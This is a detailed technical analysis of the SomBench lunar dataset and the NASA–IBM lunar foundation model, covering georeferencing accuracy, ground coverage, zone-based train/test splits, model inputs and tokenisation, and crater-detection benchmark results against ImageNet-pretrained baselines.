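Repeated photographs of the same ground can also distort statistics. The software cuts the maps again for every tile, so if 50 photographs show the same ground, the dataset holds 50 copies of its rock abundance, temperature and other mapped values. An average over all the fine tiles would count the ten photometry sites many times. Patil and colleagues advise users to remove duplicates by location before calculating regional statistics.

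### How closely the layers line up

Fraccaro and colleagues describe the layers of a tile as "pixel-aligned". The method gives every layer the same corner coordinates, but whether the layers show exactly the same ground also depends on the accuracy of the source data's coordinates. Patil and colleagues warn that offsets of tens of metres can remain even in carefully adjusted products.

Errors in locating ordinary NAC images come mainly from uncertainty about the spacecraft's position and the camera's pointing. From 50 kilometres up, a pointing error of a hundredth of a degree moves the image by almost 9 metres. *Technical Commission IV (B4)*, a volume of conference papers, gives the usual error of a point in a NAC image as less than 30 metres on the near side, with some outliers. LROC (2016) reports that the orbiter's position is uncertain by 15 metres after corrections using laser data.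 *Coordinates of Anthropogenic Features on the Moon* (2016) gives the locations of landers and other spacecraft to within 12 metres, found by combining several images of each site.

According to LROC's guide to processing NAC images, positions are significantly less accurate in images taken since 12 March 2018, when the orbiter's inertial measurement unit, which tracks the spacecraft's rotation, was turned off to save it for emergencies. Patil and colleagues don't report how many of their selected images were taken after the change.

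Another possible source of error is the reference frame, which defines where latitude and longitude start. McClernan and Dennis describe two in use for the Moon. One is based on the Moon's average rotation axis and average direction to the Earth, and the other on the distribution of its mass. The same coordinates in the two frames can refer to points up to about 875 metres apart, which is more than the width of a fine tile. An error that large is unlikely in SomBench, because NASA's archive requires the frame based on the Earth's direction. Smaller differences can still arise between products made with older and newer calculations of the Moon's motion. There are few places to check the alignment against, because the most precisely located points on the surface are a handful of reflectors that scientists use for laser measurements from the Earth.

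Orthorectification can also leave errors where the elevation model is too coarse. If a 30-metre hill is missing from the 60-metre model and the camera views it at 20 degrees from the vertical, its top ends up 11 metres out of place.

An offset of 30 metres is half a pixel in the main elevation model but 30 pixels in a NAC image. It would put a feature in the image almost two of the foundation model's 16-pixel patches away from its match in the elevation data.

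Fraccaro and colleagues ran into this problem when they prepared the test set for irregular mare patches, which uses ordinary NAC images. Some outlines from an existing catalogue didn't match the features in the images, so the team corrected them by hand.

The orthomosaics and photometry images in the fine track mostly avoid the problem, even if they are slightly out of place on the Moon. An orthomosaic and its stereo model come from the same pair of photographs. If the pair is placed 20 metres too far east, the brightness and the heights shift together, so a crater's rim in the image still lines up with the rim in the stereo model. According to Patil and colleagues, the photometry images also line up with their elevation models. Either kind of image could still be offset from the radar or temperature maps, which were made separately, but those maps have pixels of 90 metres or more.

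More NAC images could become suitable. USGS's *Improved camera pointing and spacecraft ephemeris data for Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter Camera* (2025) describes how researchers produced thousands of "controlled" polar NAC images, meaning images aligned with one another and with the laser heights. Patil and colleagues don't mention using this work, which would be most valuable near the poles, where there are no photometry sites.

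The published work does not measure how well the finished tiles line up. The technical validation consists of training standard models on the four test sets, and a model could score well on those even if some of the pretraining layers were misaligned. A more direct test would be to simulate sunlight on each stereo terrain model from the Sun's recorded direction, then measure how far the simulated image has to shift to match the photograph.

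For work that depends on exact positions, Patil and colleagues recommend using controlled images where possible, comparing several images of the same place and giving coordinates only as precisely as the data allow, advice they adapt from *Where Is That Crater?* (Wagner, Henriksen and colleagues, 2024). A thousandth of a degree of latitude is about 30 metres on the Moon, so five decimal places would imply an accuracy of about 30 centimetres. For an unprojected image, they also suggest giving the feature's row and column, so other researchers can find it even if its coordinates later change.

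## Which ground the dataset covers and how test areas are kept apart

The coarse and fine tracks have almost the same number of tiles but show very different amounts of ground. A coarse tile is 100 times as wide as a fine one, so it covers 10,000 times the area. Neither paper converts its tile counts into areas, but the conversion needs only the width of a tile and the radius of the Moon, which USGS's *Lunar Grid Reference System Rasters and Shapefiles* gives as 1,737.4 kilometres. A sphere of radius R has a surface area of 4πR², which comes to about 37.9 million square kilometres. The areas in this table are calculated from the published counts:

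| | Coarse track | Fine track |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 963,609 | 1,000,113 |
| Ground in one tile | 2,621 km² | 0.262 km² |
| All tiles added together | 2.53 billion km² | 262,000 km² |
| Compared with the Moon's surface | about 67 times | about 0.7% |
| Tiles needed to cover the Moon once | about 14,500 | about 145 million |

On average, a place on the Moon therefore appears in about 67 coarse tiles, but the great majority of places appear in no fine tile.

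The number of coarse tiles that include a given place varies widely around the average of 67. The team selected about 7,300 Wide Angle Camera images of the ten photometry sites, or roughly 730 per site. If 85% of these went into tiles, as in the selection as a whole, the ground at each site could appear in about 600 coarse tiles. Other places must then average fewer than 67. Neither paper maps how often each place appears, so the average can't rule out gaps, such as the possible ring without coarse tiles just outside the polar grids.

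For the fine track, 0.7% is an upper limit, because ground that appears in several images is counted each time. Of the 1,107 source images, 675 are of just ten sites. If every source image yielded the average of about 900 tiles, and all the images of a site covered exactly the same ground, the track would cover about 105,000 square kilometres, or 0.28% of the Moon's surface.

### Counting places instead of tiles

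Patil and colleagues recommend removing duplicates by location before computing regional statistics, evaluating a model region by region, or drawing a smaller sample.

About 14,500 coarse tiles would cover the Moon once if they fitted together perfectly. A random draw of that many tiles would miss about 37% of the surface and cover some places two or three times, even if the dataset's tiles were spread evenly over the Moon. The real tiles cluster around favoured places, so a random draw would miss more.

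Searching for tiles with identical corners won't find most duplicates either. Each photograph starts at a different point on the ground, so two tiles of the same crater may be offset by several kilometres. The catalogue gives every tile's corner coordinates, so a researcher can measure how much any two tiles overlap. To reduce duplication, the researcher could lay a grid over each zone and keep one tile per cell, or keep all the tiles but give each a smaller weight where many overlap. For a study of lighting, it makes more sense to keep several tiles of each place with different Sun angles.

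### Few tiles at the poles

All ten photometry sites lie within 21 degrees of the equator, and seven of them, with 455 of the 675 images, are on the Moon's near side. The other fine-track sources are more widely spread but add little high-latitude ground. The seven-band reflectance map, which stops at 60 degrees latitude, is available for 98.6% of fine tiles, so at most 1.4% of them can lie beyond 60 degrees, compared with 13% of the Moon's surface. In the coarse track, 12.5% of tiles lack the map, which suggests a much more even spread over latitude, although some may lack it for other reasons.

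The polar-only layers, such as permanent shadow, average sunlight and hydrogen, exist for 6,871 coarse tiles (0.7% of the coarse track) and about 6,070 fine tiles (0.6% of the fine track). The ice stability layer exists for only 4,782 fine tiles. Fraccaro and colleagues give about 6,900 polar tiles per track, which fits the coarse track but is too high for the fine one.

This scarcity arises partly because only 1.5% of the Moon's surface lies beyond 80 degrees latitude, so a sample spread evenly over the surface would also contain few polar tiles. The coarse polar tiles have a combined area of 18 million square kilometres, about 31 times the area beyond 80 degrees. Many of them are partly empty, but the coarse track still covers typical polar ground many times over.

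The fine track has little polar coverage. Its 6,072 polar tiles cover less than 1,600 square kilometres in total, which is less than the area of one coarse tile and about 0.3% of the area beyond 80 degrees. None of these tiles can come from the photometry sites, so they must come from the orthomosaics. At the average of 900 tiles per source, seven orthomosaics would have been enough to supply them.

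The hydrogen and laser albedo layers are also rare partly by choice, because the dataset includes them only in the polar tiles even though their source maps extend well beyond those tiles. The hydrogen map starts at 60 degrees latitude and covers almost nine times the area beyond 80 degrees, so using the whole map would have made the hydrogen layer far more common in the coarse track.

Only about one tile in 150 is polar, which fits poorly with the project's aims. Searching for ice at the poles is one of the three uses that NASA put first, and IBM Research adds that NASA wants to document the Moon's smaller craters, "especially at the poles". Reuters, in a report carried by The Star, also lists the search for ice in permanently shadowed regions among the model's uses. Photographs are least useful in shadow, where the pixels carry no information, as Engadget's *NASA and IBM made an AI model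 for exploring the Moon* explains. A model has to rely on heights, temperatures and other measurements there, and several of the most relevant layers exist only for the polar tiles.

Patil and colleagues advise users to treat the polar-only layers as inputs that are only sometimes available. A researcher could also draw polar tiles more often during training. For polar tiles to make up a tenth of the training examples, each would have to appear about 17 times as often as a non-polar tile. That would train the model more on polar ground, but in the fine track the extra examples would repeat the same few places.

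### Why a random split would leak

To test whether a model works on ground it wasn't trained on, researchers have to keep some out of its training data. They usually assign each example at random to a training set, a validation set for monitoring progress and choosing between versions of the model, or a test set for the final evaluation. With SomBench, this would cause leakage, meaning that test ground, or near-copies of it, would also be in the training data.

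The size of the problem is easy to calculate. If 80% of tiles go to training at random, and a place appears in n tiles, the chance that a test tile of that place has at least one counterpart in training is

1 − 0.2^(n−1)

This probability is 80% for a place that appears twice, 96% for one that appears three times and 99.8% for one that appears five times. It is practically 100% at the coarse track's average of 67 appearances.

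The counterpart would usually be a photograph taken under different light, so the two might not look alike. But the heights, slopes and minerals in both tiles come from the same maps. A model could predict the heights in the test tile well by reproducing heights from its training data, so its score would be a poor measure of how it would perform on new ground.

Fraccaro and colleagues attribute these near-copies to both overlapping windows and repeated photographs. But the cutting rules allow so little overlap within one image that repeated photographs must account for nearly all of them.

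### Assigning whole zones

Patil and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 90 map zones, as a whole, to training, validation or test, and put each tile in the same group as its zone. Because no tile crosses a zone boundary, all photographs of a place are in the same group.

Both tracks use the same assignment. Otherwise, a coarse training tile could show the same ground as a fine test tile, along with that ground's temperature, minerals and gravity.

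Juan Bernabé-Moreno, a director at IBM Research, told Engadget that the team had divided the Moon into wedges "like an orange" after earlier attempts to train the model were a "complete disaster". The comparison is close, although the equator cuts each wedge in two, and the halves can go to different groups. The wedges only determined which ground the model trained on. Fraccaro and colleagues still trained it in the usual way, by having it predict hidden parts of the data, although Engadget's account implies that the wedges replaced this method.

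Each zone runs from the equator to about 80 degrees latitude, so it covers nearly the full range of latitudes in its hemisphere and therefore a wide range of Sun heights. If the team had held out a band of latitude instead, the test images would have differed from the training images in lighting as well as location.

Each pole has only one zone, so assigning zones whole would have put an entire pole in a single group: training, validation or test. Patil and colleagues instead divided each polar cap into areas for all three groups, and they report that overlapping tiles always stay in the same group. Neither paper gives the shape of these areas or explains how the team handled tiles on their borders. The coarse polar tiles overlap so heavily that chains of them probably run across much of each cap. To keep overlapping tiles together, the division would have to follow gaps in the coverage or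 leave some tiles out.

The target was 80% for training and 10% each for validation and test. Whole zones contain different numbers of tiles, so the actual shares differ:

| Group | Target | Coarse track | Fine track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 78.3% (about 754,500 tiles) | 75.1% (about 751,100) |
| Validation | 10% | 12.0% (about 115,600) | 15.7% (about 157,000) |
| Test | 10% | 9.7% (about 93,500) | 9.2% (about 92,000) |

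The fine track is further from the target, probably because so many of its tiles come from a few places. The ten photometry sites fall into only eight zones, judging by their coordinates. One zone contains both the March 17 Impact and Mare Impact Melt sites, whose 134 images make up 12% of the track's sources. If those images yielded an average number of tiles, moving that zone from training to validation would move about 12% of the track's tiles.

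The same concentration limits what the fine test set can show. Its 92,000 tiles cover at most 24,000 square kilometres, and many may be repeated views of one or two sites. Researchers who report results for these tiles should also report how many separate places they represent.

The training and validation groups are for pretraining, and the test group is for evaluation and fine-tuning on particular tasks. The catalogue records each tile's group, so other researchers can use the same split. Patil and colleagues warn that pretraining on test tiles would invalidate comparisons on the labelled test sets. They also advise anyone who makes a different split to keep the zones whole.

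### What the zones do not separate

The zones prevent the same ground from appearing in two groups, but neighbouring ground can be in different groups. Patil and colleagues describe no empty strip between zones, so a test tile can touch a training tile at the boundary. A large crater there could have half its rim in each group. At the equator, where a zone is 243 kilometres wide, even a coarse tile in the middle is only 96 kilometres from the next zone. At 60 degrees latitude, the distance is 35 kilometres, less than the width of a tile.

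Similar terrain also occurs in many zones. A lava plain 1,000 kilometres wide crosses at least four strips, and its lava may look similar in all of them. A model can legitimately apply what it learns from one part of such a plain to another, and most users want it to do so. A good score on the test zones therefore shows only that a model can handle new examples of familiar terrain. To test a model on an unfamiliar type, a researcher would have to keep every example of that type out of training.

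The finished maps also link the groups, because they were made using data from the whole Moon. The reflectance mosaics, for example, use one brightness formula fitted to images from all over the surface, including what are now test zones. This probably matters little, since a formula with a few constants can hold almost no information about any one place. The coarsest maps link the groups more directly near boundaries. Because gravity pixels are so large and the software blends neighbouring ones, a training tile at the edge of its zone can contain gravity values that partly reflect test ground.

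A more serious overlap probably affects the labelled set of small craters. Patil and colleagues say that labelled tiles taken from the pretraining corpus come from its test group, but they cut the small-crater squares separately, from images of six photometry sites in six different zones. If nine of the 90 zones went to the test group at random, the chance that all six sites landed there is about one in seven million. The lunar model's pretraining data therefore almost certainly included some of this ground, though without the crater labels. That could give it an advantage over the comparison models, which were trained on everyday photographs.

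The labelled set of larger craters avoids this problem because all 1,000 of its tiles come from the test group. But fine-tuning uses some of those tiles for training and others for testing. The zone assignment doesn't separate them, so whether they cover any of the same ground depends on how the makers divided the labelled set.

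## What the model takes from the dataset

The lunar foundation model receives nine of SomBench's 32 layers as images. Most of the others, including the temperature, hydrogen and gravity maps, reach it only as one average per tile. Fraccaro and colleagues count 11 modalities: the nine images, one group of map averages, and one group of eight values for lighting, viewing angle and position.

| What the model receives | Modalities | SomBench layers |
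|---|---|---|
| Images in coarse tiles | 5 | WAC visible; WAC ultraviolet; elevation, slope and aspect at 60 m |
| Images in fine tiles | 4 | NAC; elevation, slope and aspect at 3 m |
| Averages from maps | 1 | 15 layers: global temperature, polar temperature, regolith temperature anomaly, rock abundance, H-parameter, ice stability depth, average sunlight, laser albedo, roughness, seven-band reflectance, titanium, microscopic iron, polar minerals, hydrogen, gravity |
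| Lighting, viewing angle and position | 1 | none (the values come from the catalogue) |
| Probably nothing | 0 | 8 layers: radar reflectivity, radar polarisation ratio, Multiband Imager minerals, Multiband Imager reflectance, permanent shadow, morphologic mosaic, 100-metre reflectance mosaic, geologic map |

No training example contains all 11 modalities. A coarse tile has at most seven (five images and the two groups of values), and a fine tile has at most six. Fine tiles in SomBench also come with the 60-metre elevation, slope and aspect maps, but the model uses only the 3-metre versions for these tiles.

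### What one average per tile leaves out

A map with 240-metre pixels has about 213 by 213 of them in a coarse tile. Averaging turns those 45,000 values into one number.

If a polar tile is at 150 K everywhere except for a crater floor 10 kilometres square at 50 K, its average temperature is 146.2 K. The floor covers only 100 of the tile's 2,621 square kilometres, or 3.8%. The model would receive the same value for a tile at a uniform 146.2 K, which would have no cold crater floor where ice might last. Averaging also hides rocky ground around a young crater. If rocks cover 10% of an area 5 kilometres square and 0.4% of the rest of the tile, the average is 0.49%.

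The averages still carry regional information, such as whether a tile lies on titanium-rich lava. But during pretraining, the model can't learn that a particular crater wall is rocky or a particular hollow is cold, because its input doesn't include the locations of rocks or cold ground within the tile.

Averaging loses much less in a fine tile, where a 240-metre map has only four pixels and a 15-kilometre map has one. But the stored value can describe far more ground than the photograph shows, most of all for gravity.

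The temperature inputs also leave out variation over time. The dataset has maps for different times of the lunar day, but the model receives an average only from the map closest to the time of the photograph, plus one from its polar counterpart in polar tiles. These inputs therefore don't show how much a place cools at night, although the rock abundance and H-parameter averages contain some of that information.

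This affects one of the uses IBM Research proposes, making sharper heat maps. The pretrained model can predict a tile's average temperature but has never processed a temperature map as an image, so a researcher would have to train it further with such maps. The fine-tuning software lets users add new kinds of image, as Fraccaro and colleagues did with the temperature and ice stability maps in the polar test set.

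### Two lists of inputs that disagree

Fraccaro and colleagues give two lists of the maps that the model received as averages, and the lists don't match. Their inventory of the dataset marks every map layer except the geologic map as an input. A more detailed list, which names the individual values, omits radar, permanent shadow and the morphologic mosaic. It includes the microscopic iron values from Kaguya's Multiband Imager, but not the main mineral maps or the reflectance images.

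The detailed list is probably the right one. It contains 29 different values (one of the iron values is printed twice), close to the 28 that Fraccaro and colleagues give in their text. They don't explain the difference, but adding every band of the missing layers would bring the total to nearly 50. They also name "extension to the full modality stack" as future work, which implies that the present model doesn't use every modality.

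The model's use of the 100-metre reflectance mosaic is the least certain. The detailed list includes a reflectance value at 643 nanometres, which could come from either that mosaic or the coarser seven-band one. The team probably left out the geologic map because an average of its codes would mean nothing. The team could instead have given the model the share of each tile that each rock unit covers.

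The difference between the lists matters most for minerals. On the detailed list, the only maps of olivine, pyroxene and plagioclase come from Kaguya's Spectral Profiler and cover only the polar tiles. If that list is correct, the model received no estimates of these minerals for more than 99% of its tiles, and no radar data for any tile. Twelve of the 29 values exist only for polar tiles, so the model gets at most 17 for the other tiles, and seven of those are brightness values from the Wide Angle Camera.

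The team published its pretraining configuration file with the model's weights. Anyone planning to rely on a particular map should check the fields in that file first.

### Turning images into tokens

The training method follows the one Jakubik, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *TerraMind*. They trained their model on about nine million samples of satellite radar, optical images, elevation, land cover, vegetation, coordinates and written captions. According to IBM Research, the lunar team chose the design because it handles different data types and resolutions well and can fill in missing or noisy values.

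Combining inputs helped on Earth, though not always by much. In an early experiment on mapping water, Jakubik and colleagues scored 61.0 with radar alone, 72.7 with optical images alone and 73.8 with both.

Fraccaro and colleagues train the lunar model on 256-pixel squares cut from the corners of 512-pixel tiles. A coarse training image is 25.6 kilometres wide and a fine one is 256 metres wide. Each image contains a 16-by-16 grid of patches. A patch is 16 pixels wide, which is 1.6 kilometres in the coarse track and 16 metres in the fine one.

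A separate program called a tokeniser converts each patch into a code. The team trained nine tokenisers, one for each kind of image, before training the main model. A tokeniser works in three steps:

1. An encoder reduces the patch to five numbers.
2. The tokeniser rounds each number to one of a few allowed levels. The five numbers have 8, 8, 8, 6 and 5 levels, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 15,360 possible combinations. Each combination is one token.
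3. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from the tokens. It starts from random noise and removes the noise gradually, with the tokens as a guide.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. What each token represents is learned during this process, not chosen in advance. One token might come to represent a smooth plain and another the sunlit half of a crater rim.

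A visible-light patch contains 1,280 numbers (256 pixels at five wavelengths). A single token can't preserve them all, so a small crater inside the patch may be lost. Jakubik and colleagues accept this loss of detail because they want similar patches to get the same token.

The model therefore also receives patches as their original pixel values. Learned weighted sums of the pixels convert each patch into the list of numbers that the model works with internally. The pixels supply fine detail, and the tokens give the model a limited set of answers to choose from. Jakubik and colleagues report that using both worked better than training mainly on tokens.

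### Lighting, position and map averages as tokens

The eight values are the incidence, emission and phase angles, the direction of the sunlight, the latitude and longitude where the Sun is directly overhead, and the latitude and longitude of the tile's centre. Because lighting changes a photograph so much, Fraccaro and colleagues give the model these values directly instead of having it infer them from the pixels. This removes some ambiguities. For example, a crater lit from the east can look like a dome lit from the west.

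The model receives each value as text. The software divides the value's range into intervals, then writes the field's name and the limits of the interval that contains the value. For example, a longitude of 87.49 degrees falls in the interval from 87.25 to 87.50, and that interval becomes one token. The software treats the map averages the same way. TerraMind already used quarter-degree intervals for coordinates, and the lunar team extended the idea to lighting and maps.

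Each token covers a quarter of a degree of longitude, or 7.6 kilometres at the equator, so it gives only an approximate position. Nearby points can also fall into different intervals. Longitudes of 87.49 and 87.51 degrees are about 600 metres apart at the equator but produce different tokens, and the model has to learn from the data that the two intervals are neighbours.

Some of the eight values can be calculated from the others. If φ and λ are the latitude and longitude of the tile, and φₛ and λₛ those of the point where the Sun is overhead, the incidence angle i on level ground is given by

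cos i = sin φ sin φₛ + cos φ cos φₛ cos(λ − λₛ)

When the Sun is overhead on the equator at 30 degrees east, a tile on the equator at 87.49 degrees east has an incidence angle of 57.49 degrees. When training hides the incidence angle but leaves the positions visible, the model can in principle learn how the angle depends on them.

The two papers leave it unclear what point the position values refer to. Fraccaro and colleagues describe them as the centre of the tile, but Patil and colleagues list centre latitude and longitude among the fields they copied from each photograph's archive record. The centre of a long WAC image can be hundreds of kilometres from a tile near one end of the image. Even if the values do give the tile's centre, a training image cut from the corner of a coarse tile is centred 12.8 kilometres north or south of that point and 12.8 kilometres east or west of it. Neither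 paper mentions a correction for this. The map averages may also describe the whole tile, which covers four times the area of the training image.

### Predicting the missing tokens

Each training example gives the model part of the data for one place and asks for another part:

1. The software picks a tile and finds out which modalities it has.
2. It randomly divides a fixed number of input tokens among those modalities, then makes a second random division for the tokens the model has to predict.
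3. It chooses individual patches at random within each image, and runs of neighbouring tokens within the two groups of values.
4. The model's encoder combines the inputs, which can include both tokens and pixels.
5. The decoder assigns a probability to every possible token at each position it has to predict.
6. The training program compares these probabilities with the correct tokens and adjusts the weights.

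The random divisions in step 2 come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of fractions that add up to 1. For M modalities with fractions p₁ to p_M, the probability density is proportional to

p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × … × p_M^(α_M−1)

The α values control how evenly the tokens are divided among modalities. When they are well below 1, most of the tokens usually come from one or two modalities. When they are large and equal, every modality gets a similar share. A very small fraction rounds down to zero tokens, so the model sometimes receives nothing from a modality. The model might have to predict slope from a few patches of elevation in one example, and elevation from a photograph and the direction of the Sun in the next.

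The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty would be 9.64 if the model guessed evenly among all 15,360 image tokens, and 0.69 if it gave the correct token a probability of one half.

For a given probability on the correct token, the penalty for a wrong token is the same whether it represents nearly identical ground or something completely different. The penalty doesn't measure errors in metres or degrees, which matters when the model generates an elevation map.

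### Training on both tracks

Fraccaro and colleagues trained the model on 16 H100 processors. At each step, every processor independently takes a batch of either coarse or fine tiles. The training program averages the adjustments from all 16 and applies them to one shared set of weights, so most steps reflect both kinds of tile.

The model never receives a NAC image and a WAC image of the same ground in one example, so pretraining can't teach it to predict metre-scale detail from the surrounding region, or the reverse. Only the shared weights and the two groups of values, such as position and average temperature, connect the tracks.

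Fraccaro and colleagues argue that training on one resolution at a time can't teach a model how regional context and fine detail constrain each other. Their own method doesn't teach this directly either, since it never shows the model both together. It may still help if the same visual patterns occur at both scales. A crater 20 pixels wide looks much the same whether it is 20 metres or 2 kilometres across. The team acknowledges that it hasn't trained comparable models on each track separately, which it would need to do to test whether mixing the tracks helps. It also hasn't trained a version without the lighting values, so the benefit of supplying them is unmeasured too.

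The model is small by current standards. Its encoder and decoder have 12 layers each, and a standard encoder of this size has about 85 million weights. Training took 150,000 steps with 1,536 examples per step, or 230 million examples in total. The two training groups contain about 1.5 million tiles, so each tile supplied roughly 150 examples on average, each with a different random choice of inputs and targets.

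The final run used 1,100 processor-hours, or just under three days on 16 processors. This excludes the nine tokenisers and any earlier attempts. A similarly sized version of TerraMind took six days on 32 A100 processors, which are older and slower.

The team also used FlexiViT, which resizes the learned formula for converting pixels, to make the patch size adjustable after pretraining. Patches 8 pixels wide divide a 256-pixel-wide image into 1,024 pieces, while 16-pixel patches divide it into 256. Smaller patches help with small features but require more computing.

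### What the model generates

The model can also generate a missing image by predicting all of its tokens, which the matching tokeniser's decoder turns into pixels. Fraccaro and colleagues used this to check what the model had learned. They published a few examples without measuring the average error, and they caution against treating the generated images as scientific data.

The model did best when it generated slope and aspect from elevation. In both tracks, the generated maps closely followed the real ones, including crater rims and the directions of ridges. This is also the easiest case, because ordinary software can calculate the exact answer with a short formula.

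In a harder test of whether the model uses the lighting values, Fraccaro and colleagues gave it the elevation of one place with two different sets of lighting values and compared the generated images with real WAC photographs. With the Sun at a moderately low angle, the generated image was close to the photograph. With the Sun near the horizon, many details were wrong, but the shadows fell in the right direction. This suggests the model responds to the lighting values, although the evidence comes from a single place.

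In the most demanding examples, the model started from a visible-light image and generated everything else in turn, using each result as input for the next, so an early mistake could affect all later results. Craters and ridges appeared in the right places in the elevation maps, but in one example the whole surface was too high or too low, an error that Fraccaro and colleagues say they often saw. Some map averages, including gravity and roughness, were close to the true values, while others were further off. Latitude and longitude were frequently wrong by tens of degrees, and 10 degrees of latitude is about 300 kilometres on the Moon.

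These errors are understandable because shading in a photograph depends on slope, and raising the whole landscape by 1,000 metres doesn't change any slope. A photograph of ordinary cratered ground also gives little indication of its longitude. The model had to estimate both height and longitude from the image, so the examples don't show how well it would estimate absolute height if it were also given the correct position. For now, a generated elevation map may be useful for the shape of a crater, but the laser measurements are the better source for its height above the reference sphere.

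## The four labelled test sets and the results on them

The four labelled sets in SomBench provide the clearest evidence of the model's quality. Fraccaro and colleagues fine-tuned the model on part of each set and scored it on the rest. The model clearly beat models pretrained on everyday photographs at finding larger craters and at reproducing a map of ice prospectivity near the poles. It roughly tied with the best of them on small craters and irregular mare patches.

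| Labelled set | Source of the labels | Training / validation / test examples | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse craters | Robbins catalogue of craters mapped by hand | 800 / 100 / 100 | mean average precision |
| Fine craters | circles drawn by hand for SomBench | 289 / 56 / 63 or 645 / 59 / 62 | mean average precision |
| Irregular mare patches | an existing catalogue, partly corrected by hand | 100 / 20 / 10 | overlap of areas |
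| Polar ice prospectivity | an expert formula applied to eight maps | 108 / 23 or 24 / 25 | root-mean-square error |

Where the table gives two figures, the dataset paper and the model paper disagree.

### The comparison models and the untrained copy

Six of the comparison models were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and ConvNeXt-V2 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. ViT, SwinV2-B and DaViT are transformers, like the lunar model, and they divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. SwinV2-B performed best of the six on most measures, and IBM's announcement uses it as the baseline.

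None of the six models had been pretrained on images of the Moon, or even on satellite images of the Earth. The tests therefore compare lunar pretraining with pretraining on ordinary photographs. They can't show whether combining many kinds of lunar data works better than training a simpler model on lunar photographs alone.

A high score could also come from the lunar model's design, so Fraccaro and colleagues fine-tuned a copy with the same design but random starting weights. Any advantage of the pretrained model over this copy should come mostly from pretraining. They also tested a ResNet-50 with random weights.

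Every model used the same labelled examples, splits and scoring, but the training settings differed. For the pretrained lunar model, the team used layer-wise learning-rate decay, which changes the early layers more slowly to preserve what they have already learned. In the crater tests, each layer learned at 65% of the rate of the layer above it, so the first of the 12 layers learned at less than 1% of the full rate. The comparison models and the untrained copy used the same rate for every layer.

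Fraccaro and colleagues describe the slower schedule as standard for transformers pretrained by masked autoencoding, which trains a model to fill in hidden parts of an image. Their ViT baseline was pretrained this way but didn't use the slower schedule, so it may have scored lower than it could have.

They also compared three ways of adapting the lunar model. Full fine-tuning adjusts all its weights. A frozen model keeps its pretrained weights, and only the newly added parts that produce the answer are trained. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise that leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a small correction:

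W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are two narrow matrices that training adjusts, r is their shared inner dimension and α sets the size of the correction. The team used r = 16 and α = 32. A 768 by 768 weight matrix has 589,824 numbers, while its A and B together have 24,576, about 4% as many.

Most scores are averages over five runs with different random seeds, given with their standard deviation. The seed affects, for example, the starting values of the new parts and the order of the training examples. The test examples stay the same, so the standard deviation doesn't show whether another set of test images would produce the same ranking.

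### Coarse craters from the Robbins catalogue

S. J. Robbins published the crater catalogue in 2019 after searching the whole Moon several times by eye, mostly in Wide Angle Camera mosaics. It contains 2,033,574 craters, of which 1,296,879 are at least 1 kilometre wide. Robbins aimed to include nearly all craters larger than 1 to 2 kilometres.

Patil and colleagues chose 1,000 Wide Angle Camera tiles from the zones held out of pretraining and converted the catalogue's craters into bounding boxes. There are about 114 boxes per tile, and the median box is about 16.5 pixels (1.65 kilometres) wide. All the images have incidence angles between 60 and 80 degrees, at which shadows make craters easy to see. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the model finds craters when the Sun is high.

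A model has to draw a box around each crater and give a confidence score. The scoring program compares each predicted box with the catalogue's box using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

For a crater of median size, a box of the right size that is one pixel off both horizontally and vertically has an IoU of 0.79. If the box is two pixels off in both directions, the IoU is 0.63.

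Average precision (AP) combines precision, the share of predicted craters that are correct, and recall, the share of real craters that the model finds, across confidence thresholds. AP@50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, and AP@75 requires at least 0.75, so the box that is two pixels off would count only for AP@50. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A perfect detector scores 1 on all three measures.

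| Model | mAP, half the training data | mAP, all the training data | AP@75, half | AP@75, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.2541 ± 0.0018 | 0.2537 ± 0.0034 | 0.2213 ± 0.0028 | 0.2174 ± 0.0072 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.2539 ± 0.0014 | 0.2581 ± 0.0017 | 0.2214 ± 0.0030 | 0.2263 ± 0.0027 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.2313 ± 0.0027 | 0.2420 ± 0.0047 | 0.1862 ± 0.0041 | 0.2028 ± 0.0086 |
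| ConvNeXt-V2 | 0.2303 ± 0.0034 | 0.2396 ± 0.0037 | 0.1829 ± 0.0087 | 0.2014 ± 0.0080 |
| Untrained copy | 0.2197 ± 0.0027 | 0.2289 ± 0.0037 | 0.1781 ± 0.0038 | 0.1893 ± 0.0073 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1993 ± 0.0007 | 0.2148 ± 0.0018 | 0.1572 ± 0.0038 | 0.1762 ± 0.0038 |
| Lunar model, frozen | 0.1617 ± 0.0026 | 0.1871 ± 0.0024 | 0.1081 ± 0.0040 | 0.1317 ± 0.0038 |

With half the training data, the fully fine-tuned lunar model scores 0.0228 higher in mAP than SwinV2-B, a gap more than eight times the larger of their two standard deviations. It also scores 16% higher than a copy without pretraining, so pretraining helped.

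IBM says that the model "outperforms SwinV2-B by nearly 19% using just half the training data". A reader could easily take this to mean that SwinV2-B had all the data. The figure actually matches AP@75 with both models trained on half:

| Comparison | Lunar model | SwinV2-B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP@75, both with half the data | 0.2213 | 0.1862 | 19% |
| AP@50, both with half the data | 0.6100 | 0.5849 | 4% |
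| mAP, both with half the data | 0.2541 | 0.2313 | 10% |
| mAP, lunar model with half and SwinV2-B with all | 0.2541 | 0.2420 | 5% |
| mAP, both with all the data (lunar model with LoRA) | 0.2581 | 0.2420 | 7% |

The 19% gain is calculated correctly, but it comes from the measure with the largest gain. The gain shrinks to 4% when less accurate boxes also count, so the lunar model's advantage is mostly in placing boxes accurately. This could be useful to someone measuring crater sizes, but it matters less to someone who only needs rough crater locations.

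The 5% gain is the best evidence that the lunar model needs fewer labels. The lunar model scored higher after training on 400 tiles than SwinV2-B did after training on 800. When the team doubled the training data, the lunar model's score stayed the same with full fine-tuning and rose by less than 2% with LoRA.

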